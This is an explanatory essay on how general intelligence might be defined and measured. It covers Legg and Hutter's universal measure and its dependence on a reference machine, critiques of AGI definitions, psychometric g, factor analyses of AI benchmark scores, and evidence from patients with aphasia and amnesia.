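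K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. The agent's score, Υ (upsilon), is the sum (Σ) of the products for all computable environments. Legg and Hutter leave out environments that no program can describe, because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them and most have little structure to learn.

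The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A formula with fourth powers also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 but then gives 58, which would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that also guess the simpler pattern.

In this context, a simple environment is not necessarily an easy one. An environment with intricate rules that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex, but every agent succeeds in it.

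Three environments are enough to show how the infinite sum works. Suppose their complexities are one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 0.95 in the first, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three. The specialist's total is 0.475 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5375, slightly higher than the generalist's 0.6 × 7/8 = 0.525. If the weights are reversed, the generalist's total is still 0.525, but the specialist's falls to about 0.219.

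| Agent | Rewards in the three environments | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.95, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5375 | 0.219 |
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The agents are exactly the same in both columns. Only the answer to the question "which environment is simplest?" has changed.

### What counts as simple

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A chess game might take one line in a language with a built-in chess command and hundreds of lines in another. To define K, Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, a universal computer on which to measure program length.

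They argue that the choice hardly matters. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the complexity of anything. They expect this number to be small for reasonable machines.

However, complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a small difference in bits can make a large difference in weight. Ten bits change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example above, two bits were enough to reverse the ranking, since the first environment's complexity rose from one bit to three and the third's fell from three to one.

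Hutter later helped to show how serious the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which the first action leads either to the maximum reward for ever or to no reward for ever. They prove that some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, an agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999 and one that makes the wrong move scores below 0.001, regardless of how well either would do in other environments.

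The same method works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is the ideal that the measure was meant to reward. Leike and Hutter show that for any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to zero, while agents that make a different first move score close to one. For any agent that a computer can run, there is also a reference machine on which it scores very close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

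Bill Hibbard had proved a related result in 2009, which he recalls in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He showed that someone can choose a reference machine to favor any single environment. A chess enthusiast could pick one under which chess makes up almost all of intelligence.

Nobody has found an agreed test for separating natural universal machines, which might give sensible results, from contrived ones like these. Legg and Hutter suggested choosing the universal machine with the fewest internal states. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translations to and from a standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation never settles on a stable answer.

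The weights cause another difficulty even when the machine is fixed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the measure favours agents that do well in simple ones. Each environment above 100 bits has a weight of less than one part in 10^30, so an agent could fail in a million of them with almost no effect on its score. Much of what people consider intelligent behaviour, such as running a hospital, presumably takes place in environments this complex.

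None of this makes universal intelligence incoherent. Once someone has fixed the reference machine, the formula gives every agent an exact score, though nobody can calculate it in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The formula also can't rank agents independently of human choices. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the same sum works over a smaller set of environments. With a finite list of tasks and openly stated weights, the sum is very close to the expected performance that Dhar and colleagues use to define generality.

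### Could a person learn anything computable?

Hassabis's claim about Turing machines does not depend on any weighting. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computer program one step at a time. Paper removes most of the limit on memory, but time is a tighter constraint. A person working without sleep at one step per second would need nearly 32 years to complete a billion steps, which an ordinary processor can do in about a second.

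The ability to run any program is also a weak test of intelligence. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. On an unlimited grid, it can carry out any computation if somebody sets up the right starting pattern, but nobody would say that it solves problems. Similarly, the man in Searle's Chinese room could play excellent chess if his rule book contained a chess program, but that wouldn't show that he could write the book.

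Hassabis's claim, though, was about *learning* anything computable, and taken literally it is false for any system that a computer could simulate. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, someone with a copy can build a sequence that defeats it by repeatedly running the copy to see which digit it will predict next and writing down the other one. This method is itself a program, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor gets every digit wrong, and more time, memory or data won't help. Such a sequence also exists for every person if a computer could in principle simulate a human brain.

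The sequence is built to defeat one particular program, and a different program could predict it easily. The argument shows that universal learning is impossible, but Hassabis doesn't need universal learning. A more modest version of his argument survives. The range of what people can learn keeps growing as they get more time, better tools and better teaching, from farming to calculus to flying aircraft, whereas a pocket calculator with unlimited time and memory would still only do arithmetic.

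Goldfeder and colleagues reply that idealised conditions are irrelevant, because real people have finite memory, time and attention. That is a good reason to specify the resources available when making any claim of generality. A person who can learn Portuguese in two years can't learn it in an afternoon, so whether they "can learn languages" depends on the time allowed.

### A definition that no one could meet

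Goldfeder and colleagues set three requirements for a definition of AGI. It must be feasible (a system could meet it), internally consistent (any system that meets it really is general), and assessable (there is a clear way to measure progress).

They sort definitions by whether a system has to perform tasks or learn them, and by whether the tasks are everything, everything humans can do, or only the important part of either. They reject all of them. They call the definitions of Morris and colleagues and of Legg and Hutter infeasible, because finite resources can't support strong performance on so many tasks. They call the definitions of Hendrycks, Chollet and Hassabis inconsistent, because these refer to human abilities or to a limited set of tasks. They reject OpenAI's charter definition because it is limited to economically valuable work and because it requires an ever-growing list of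 tests.

The verdict on Legg and Hutter is unfair, since their measure scores every agent on a scale and does not require strong performance everywhere. The larger problem is that no definition of general intelligence could meet both of the first two requirements. A definition that covers every task counts as infeasible, and one that covers fewer counts as inconsistent, because something limited can't be general. This follows from reading "general" as "universal", the confusion Hassabis complained of.

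In ordinary usage, "general" has a looser meaning. A general practitioner treats a wide variety of complaints and sends patients elsewhere for brain surgery, and nobody thinks the job title contradicts itself. Chollet writes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but Chollet is using "general" in the same sense as the doctor's job title.

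They expect the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They answer that a word matters when it names the goal of a field, and that people who believe humans are general may aim merely to imitate humans. This is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but it applies to some definitions of AGI more than others, and it gives no reason to think the concept is empty.

Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it is capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They argue that researchers can test speed of learning, whereas a list of skills never ends.

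This goal is demanding, and it is wider than Hassabis's definition of AGI, which covers nearly any *cognitive* task that people can do. The goal also needs the kind of boundary that they criticise elsewhere. The word "useful" is meant to exclude an infinite number of pointless tasks, but they leave others to define it. No free lunch applies to learning at least as much as to performance, so the proposal is feasible only because it limits the tasks. Researchers still have to choose which new skills to time.

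Chollet's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as the closest to their own, is more precise about what fast learning means. His measure of efficiency accounts for a system's prior knowledge and experience, the scope of the tasks, and how far new situations differ from old ones. Suppose two systems each learn an unfamiliar card game in an hour, one by playing 20 hands and the other by playing a million hands against itself in simulation. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, unless its designers had already built in most of the rules. He created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this kind of efficiency.

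Legg and Hutter remarked in 2007 that solving a difficult problem immediately may only reflect experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of possibilities. They placed intelligence between the two, in learning as quickly as the problem allows.

### General over what range?

All of these definitions depend on a set of tasks, which fits Majumdar's view that the term "general" is incomplete until someone names the tasks, their weights and the resources allowed. He derives several theorems from that view in *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026).

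Majumdar proves that requiring success under every possible weighting of the tasks does not avoid this problem. One weighting puts all the weight on the system's worst task, so the system's guaranteed score is its score on that task. To be general under every weighting, a system would have to succeed at every task on the list.

He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI. His proof supports only a weaker conclusion, that small changes can disqualify systems near the borderline, as one would expect with any pass mark. Suppose a definition allows a system to fail on 10 per cent of tasks. A system that never fails under the present mix keeps its status until tasks it can't do make up more than 10 per cent of the new mix. A system that already fails on 8 per cent loses its status if about 2.2 per cent of the weight shifts to a task it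 can't do.

Majumdar also argues that no program could always decide correctly, from a system's description, whether the system is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, according to which no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every program. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run for any length of time, and Majumdar's definition includes a time limit. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, an examiner could run the system on every task and count the passes. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every system, so examiners may still be able to reach a verdict on a particular one.

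Majumdar concludes that it makes no sense to predict when AGI will arrive without naming the tasks. This criticism applies only to claims that leave the tasks unclear. Motion is also relative. A passenger asleep on a train is motionless relative to her seat and travelling at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Physicists still treat motion as real, and they say what they are measuring it against, though often the context makes it obvious.

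Someone could still abuse this freedom by choosing the tasks and weights that produce the answer they want. One safeguard is to check whether a conclusion holds under many different weightings. In the three-environment example, the specialist beats the generalist only if its best environment has more than 53 to 59 per cent of the total weight, depending on how the other two share the rest. Anyone who thinks no single environment deserves more than half the weight can therefore conclude that the generalist is ahead without choosing exact weights.

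Two systems can be compared without weighting the tasks if one does at least as well as the other on every task in the range and better on some, because it then comes out ahead or level under any weighting. Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments, no agent is better than another in this way. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that leads them to the point where they diverge, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. If the range includes only tasks that people have a use for, most of these specially constructed environments drop out, and an experienced cook can be better than a beginner in this way.

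## Correlations among test scores, in people and in AI models

Learning theory cannot determine how much the tasks people actually face have in common. Psychologists have studied that question for more than a century by giving the same people many different tests. If each test drew on a separate ability, a person's score on one would not help predict their score on another.

### Spearman's discovery

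Spearman based his idea of a common ability on the finding that schoolchildren who did well in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics also tended to be better at telling musical notes apart. Researchers have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, across many kinds of test and many cultures. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise in perfect step. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

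Because the correlations are positive, one number per person can stand in for much of the information in a whole set of scores. Suppose a psychologist gives four tests, and every pair correlates at 0.4. She rescales the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 4. She then looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that separates people most, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The tests are interchangeable in this example, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is:

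¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.4) = 2.2

The 4 × 1 comes from the tests themselves, and the 12 × 0.4 comes from the six pairs, each counted twice. Statisticians call 2.2 the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. Dividing it by the total variance of 4 gives 0.55, so one dimension accounts for 55 per cent of the variance, within the 40 to 60 per cent that psychologists usually report for g. The other three dimensions account for 15 per cent each.

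The percentage of variance that one dimension accounts for depends on the number of tests as well as on their correlations. If ten tests all correlate at 0.4, the first dimension accounts for 46 per cent of the variance. With four unrelated tests, each dimension accounts for 25 per cent. Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variance that the tests share, and would give 40 per cent for the ten tests. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

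In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared the general factors, or g factors, from independently constructed sets of tests. Krakauer reports that they correlated at more than 0.95, so someone who ranks high on one set's g will almost certainly rank high on another's. This suggests that the general factor is not an accident of the tests psychologists happened to choose. But the comparison covers only the kinds of ability that psychologists test, which rarely include comforting a child or running a meeting.

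Some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others, as vocabulary does with reading compared with imagining how an object would look from another side. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed decades of research on such patterns and arranged abilities in three levels. He put g at the top, many narrow skills at the bottom, and broad abilities in between, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned).

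Psychologists later combined Carroll's scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI. A recent version has about 16 broad abilities, including short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Carroll thought that the general factor above these abilities was real, but Horn did not.

Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. The pattern is well established, and he cites evidence that it helps to predict school results, job performance and health. Its cause is disputed. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and later proposals include the speed at which the brain processes information and a network linking its frontal and parietal lobes. But a single number can summarize many test scores without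 being their cause, just as a consumer price index summarizes thousands of prices without causing them.

### Explaining g without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear when there is no general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small processes, and a person's skill at one is unrelated to her skill at any other. Each test draws on a random half of them, so two tests share about 25. If a test score is the sum of a person's skill at the test's 50 processes, and skill at each process has a variance of 1, the score has a variance of 50. The shared processes give two tests a covariance (the variation they have in common) of about 25, so the tests correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5.

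Four such tests would have only about six of the 100 processes in common. Ten would probably have none in common, yet a psychologist would still find a strong general factor in their scores.

Thomson's account also fits the agreement between different sets of tests. Each of the 100 processes would contribute to about ten tests in a set of 20. Two such sets would therefore draw on each process nearly equally, and people's total scores on them would correlate at about 0.95.

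Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is the theory that abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. Reading well helps a child learn from a mathematics book, and reasoning well helps her follow stories. Suppose that each ability would reach its own natural limit without help, and that it also gains a fifth of the other ability's final level. A child with a limit of 48 in both reading and mathematics ends up at 60 in both, because 48 plus a fifth of 60 is 60. A child with a limit of 48 in reading but 96 in mathematics ends up at 70 in reading and 110 in mathematics. Her reading ends up 10 points higher than the first child's because she has more talent for mathematics. Across many children whose natural limits are unrelated, the final levels in the two subjects correlate at about 0.38.

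Process overlap theory, published by Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway in 2016, attributes the correlations among test scores to a few processes that most tests require. A reasoning puzzle, a long sum and a difficult paragraph need different skills, but all of them require a person to hold information in mind and ignore distractions. Someone who loses track halfway through will do badly on all three, even with a large vocabulary. Scores on the three tests will therefore correlate and produce a general factor. According to the theory, this factor reflects several separate processes that limit performance, none of which is intelligence itself.

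These theories and the theory of a single general ability all predict the same pattern of correlations, so correlations alone cannot show which is right, but experiments may be able to. For instance, mutualism predicts that teaching children to read better will eventually improve their mathematics.

If one of these theories is right, then Gopnik's denial is true of a single inner capacity, but not of breadth or adaptability.

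### A thousand identical robots

The general factor, g, describes differences between people. Suppose a thousand identical robots could each cook, translate, repair engines and learn a new trade in a week. On any given test, they would all get the same score, so there would be no correlations to calculate. If chance made their scores differ slightly, the correlations would be close to zero. A psychologist would find no g in this group, even though every robot in it was highly capable and versatile.

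Even a group of very limited systems will show a strong general factor if the better ones do better on every test. Adding 20 points to everyone's score on every test changes none of the correlations, so we can't tell from the general factor whether a group performs at a human level.

Ilić and Gignac describe a 2024 proposal by Gignac and another psychologist, Eva Szodorai, to define AGI by positive correlations among AI systems' test scores (the positive manifold). Gignac and Szodorai argued against defining it by a particular standard of performance because psychologists find general intelligence in people at all levels of ability. Their definition would match how psychologists use "general intelligence", but it would make AGI a property of a group of systems, so nobody could say whether one model on its own was an AGI.

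Positive correlations are compatible with trade-offs. In a house of a given size, a bigger kitchen leaves less room for the bathroom. But larger houses tend to have both a larger kitchen and a larger bathroom, so the two sizes correlate positively across a town. Similarly, Gopnik may be right that abilities trade off against one another within a mind, even though people who do well on one test usually do well on others.

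### AI models as test-takers

Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of tasks for AI systems) as a mental test. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 language models listed on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and removed near copies until 591 were left. Their 12 tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and one factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

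Both figures are higher than is typical for people, and Ilić and Gignac suggest some reasons. Models do not get tired or anxious, and some of the tests had over a thousand questions, so luck mattered less. With only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those psychologists give to people, since all of them used text and none measured spatial ability. But people's scores on purely verbal tests correlate at only about 0.55 to 0.60, so the similarity of the tests probably isn't the whole explanation.

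Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities beneath the general factor, as CHC theory suggests. The data did not fit that structure, so their final model had the general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They named the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training, although Krakauer describes them as having settled on achievement. Their uncertainty is reasonable under Chollet's definition of intelligence, since tests of school mathematics and medical knowledge measure skills that a model already has.

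Other researchers have found a dominant dimension with different models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. More than three-quarters of the possible scores were missing, so they also analysed smaller groups of models with complete scores.

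| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 | Principal components | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 | 7 | Principal components | 78% |
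| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 | 13 | Principal components | 90% |

The four-test example above uses principal components, which gives higher percentages than factor analysis. All three of the 90 per cent figures come from analyses with very few benchmarks or very few models. The study with the most models gives the lowest figure.

Some studies of AI models find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variance, but that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to studies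 using different and changing populations of models.

Krakauer tried to measure that change by analysing models from different periods separately on four benchmarks. The first dimension accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80 per cent among those released in the following six months. It accounted for 64 per cent among models released from September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer. He concludes that the abilities of AI systems are spreading across more dimensions, not converging on one.

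That conclusion is premature because the last group contained only four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions. Even if the scores are random, the largest dimension must account for at least a third of the variance, and it will usually account for much more. When Krakauer pooled the models from all the periods, the largest dimension accounted for about 93 per cent of the variance, and adding the newest models hardly changed this. He describes his results as provisional.

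*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea that reasoning models are less uniform. It found that estimates of a model's ability from different benchmarks agreed closely for basic pre-trained models, but less closely for models that use extra computation while answering.

Krakauer also removed the general factor from his five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation beneath the general factor. However, arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average. Removing the general factor is roughly the same as subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The five differences must add up to zero, which forces the correlations between them to average about −0.25.

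The pairs of tests that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with writing short programs. These look like two real clusters of skill, but the evidence comes from only 19 models.

### Why models improve at everything at once

Developers design each new generation of AI models to beat the last, and this alone can create strong correlations between test scores. Suppose models from 2022 average 20 points on both a history test and a programming test, and the same number of models from 2024 average 80 on both. Suppose also that within each year the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Across all the models, the scores would correlate at 0.9 because the newer models are better at both tests.

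Krakauer checked how much of his general factor came from progress over time. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by model release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first dimension then accounted for 77 per cent of the variance on five benchmarks, down from 90 per cent, so time explains part of the pattern but not most of it. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date tends to be unusually good at the other tests too.

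Models released at the same time still differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 open models and found that larger ones scored reliably higher on the general factor, after allowing for who had submitted each model and how it was adapted. Size had little or no consistent effect on most of the skills specific to single benchmarks.

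Krakauer suggests that models' scores may also correlate because developers train them on much of the same internet text. This shared text can help to explain why models improve at so many things together, though not why some models do better than others. The text contains history, law, recipes and computer code, and a larger model can learn more of all of them. Its scores will rise in all these subjects even if its knowledge of each is separate, much as in Thomson's account.

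Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. If the data contained questions from many popular benchmarks, the model's scores on all of them would rise together and the general factor would look stronger. Leaked questions from only one benchmark would instead raise that score alone and weaken its correlation with the rest. New or unpublished tests are the best safeguard, since their questions cannot be in the training data.

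Near copies of the same model are another problem. Anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and submit the result to a public leaderboard, so one family of models may count hundreds of times. Hardy and colleagues found that correcting for such effects left the overall order of models broadly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed there when they ranked models by the general factor.

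Similar benchmarks also produce a stronger general factor than varied ones. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, counted the dimensions needed to capture 90 per cent of the variance in several collections of scores. Two were enough for the 57 school and professional subjects in a single knowledge test, which 5,452 models had taken, but 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards needed eight. None of these collections includes the full range of things people do, so we can learn little from the correlations about cooking, nursing or repairing a roof.

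*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers two explanations of why one dimension is so prominent in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that improves it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for improvements in all of them because customers want models that can do many things. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

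Epoch AI's analysis slightly supports the contingent explanation. The largest dimension accounted for about half of the variance in scores. A weaker one, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models that were good at using a computer from those that were good at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at the computer-use end. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

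As with the houses in the earlier example, this can happen alongside a strong general factor. Developers with large budgets improve their models at everything, but each still has to decide what to emphasise. The distinction matters for forecasting because, if abilities come mostly from separate investments, developers will have to keep paying for progress on each kind of task, and a model may be poor at work that nobody has paid to improve.

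### Predicting scores on other tests

Whatever causes the correlations, a single score is useful if it predicts how a model will do on tests that played no part in calculating it. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks, Epoch AI says. Few models have taken all of them, so the index has to compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty:

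expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score about 73 per cent, and a model half a unit below should score about 27 per cent. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. If two benchmarks have some models in common, the method can place both on the same scale and compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

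Ho and colleagues calculated capability scores for 179 models from 38 benchmarks. They then tested the scores against data they had left out, the time horizons that the evaluation group METR publishes. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. Ho and colleagues estimated the relationship between scores and time horizons from 60 per cent of the models and checked it on the rest.

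A capability score combining many tests accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The combined score was therefore usually a better predictor than a single test. The fitted relationship gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours.

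This is good evidence that the index measures something beyond the test scores it is built from. But both the index and METR's time horizons have risen steadily, so a model's release date would also predict its time horizon fairly well. The result therefore does not separate a general ability from general progress in AI. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own data, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. Benchmarks that cover a long period tend to correlate more, because models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test.

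Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a stricter test on 27 recent models. They predicted each model's scores using only five of its other scores and data from models released before it, with a median error of 4.83 points out of 100. Knowing that a model is newer wouldn't help much here, because the predictions require estimating how good that particular model is and where its strengths lie.

However, the most accurate version of the method used two dimensions, in addition to adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty and each model's overall strength. All 133 benchmarks contributed in the same direction to the first dimension, which ranked models roughly by overall strength. The second separated tests of programming and long documents from tests of competition mathematics and online research. The median error of 4.83 points also doesn't show how large the biggest errors were.

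Predictions get worse the more the target differs from the original tests. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) found that their method could predict how models would answer new questions of a familiar type, but was not reliable when the type of test changed, which is the change that matters most for judging breadth.

Models' scores on specialised work can be especially hard to predict from their other scores. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, using two test setups for each model. Many of the benchmarks required models to use tools, write code or carry out long tasks. A single shared factor explained most of the variation in scores, and the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of setup. But scores on tests of financial analysis and biology research were hard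 to predict from the others. Difficulty was not the reason, since scores on some very hard benchmarks could be predicted quite accurately.

A single capability score is therefore useful, but only within limits. Someone choosing a model for ordinary programming or office work can reasonably expect one with a much higher score to do better, even on tasks that no benchmark includes. But a bank or a biology laboratory should test the model on its own work. The score also depends on which benchmarks go into it, and Epoch AI keeps changing the list. It added seven in the summer of 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*.

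*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question on 18 scales according to what the question demands, then uses a model's own answers to estimate how high a demand the model can meet on each scale. A model's ratings therefore stay the same whichever other models researchers test. Each of the thousand identical robots could get a high rating on every scale, even though the group would have no g. The ratings also predicted performance on unfamiliar kinds of task better than the alternatives in the study.

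## Evidence from brain injury, other animals and culture

Correlations compare people with one another, so they can't show what any one person's abilities consist of. Brain injuries provide more direct evidence. If everything a person does depended on a single capacity, damaging it would lower every ability at once. If the mind were only a collection of separate skills, an injury could destroy any one of them and leave the others intact.

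### Thinking without language

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. The men could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", but they did well at arithmetic, where order also matters, as in 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. This is evidence against the view, held by many philosophers, that people think in language. If they did, language would be a good candidate for a single general capacity.

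| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spoken sentences that depend on word order (out of 100, where guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtractions that depend on order (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Multiplication by 13, 15 and 18 (out of 36) | 36 | 32 | 33 |
| Calculations with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. The three men made only seven mistakes of that kind in 192 attempts, so they could still follow the structure of a calculation.

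S.A. took part in another experiment about twenty years later, at the age of 78. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, showed him and another man with severe aphasia, G.S., how one list of numbers turned into another, and asked them to work out the rule, such as reversing the list or adding 2 to every number. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, which was no worse than healthy people. Both also scored far above the average for their age on a test of completing patterns. People with aphasia can still play chess, solve sudoku puzzles and manage the family finances, according to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*.

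*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* makes the main objection. Patients like S.A. have lost their grammar but still understand many single words, and S.A. matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. People who can't produce meaningful language and fail even at matching words to pictures do reason poorly, perhaps because they have also lost their inner speech. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often damage neighbouring regions along with the language areas. This is plausible, and it makes a patient who still reasons better evidence than one who doesn't. The cases show convincingly that adults can reason without grammar, but less certainly that they can reason without words.

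All of these patients learned to reason while they still had language. Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign may grow up for years with almost no language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, report that such children can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have an intellectual disability but close to typical language.

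These findings are about human brains. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. He may be right, since faculties that are separate in humans need not be separate in other kinds of mind.

### Reasoning without new memories

The best-known case of amnesia is Henry Molaison, long known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts or events. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 about two years after it. He could keep a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by repeating it to himself, but forgot it soon after he stopped. He also got better over three days at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising.

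H.M. could reason about a new problem and acquire a new motor skill, but he could not have learned a new job that depended on remembering names, places and instructions. His IQ score did not reflect this deficit. Adaptability looks like one ability in a healthy person, but it depends on several systems, and an injury can damage some while sparing others.

### Regions that many hard tasks share

Scans also show a brain network that looks much more general. The multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, it responds to mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and computer code, but not to ordinary language or to thinking about what other people believe.

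A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. For example, *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language areas respond when people look at pictures of events, but that S.A. and P.R. could understand such pictures despite extensive damage to those areas. Evidence that the multiple-demand network is necessary therefore has to come from people with injuries to it.

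*The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, by Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, reports a study of 80 people whose brain injuries were at least two years old. The researchers used each person's age and reading test score to estimate how well they would have done on two reasoning tests before the injury, and compared the estimate with their actual score. They then measured how much of the injury fell within the multiple-demand network and within the language areas.

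People with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more reasoning ability (a correlation of −0.30), while the correlation for damage to the language areas was close to zero. Only damage to the language areas predicted a lower score on a test of naming as many words as possible that begin with a given letter.

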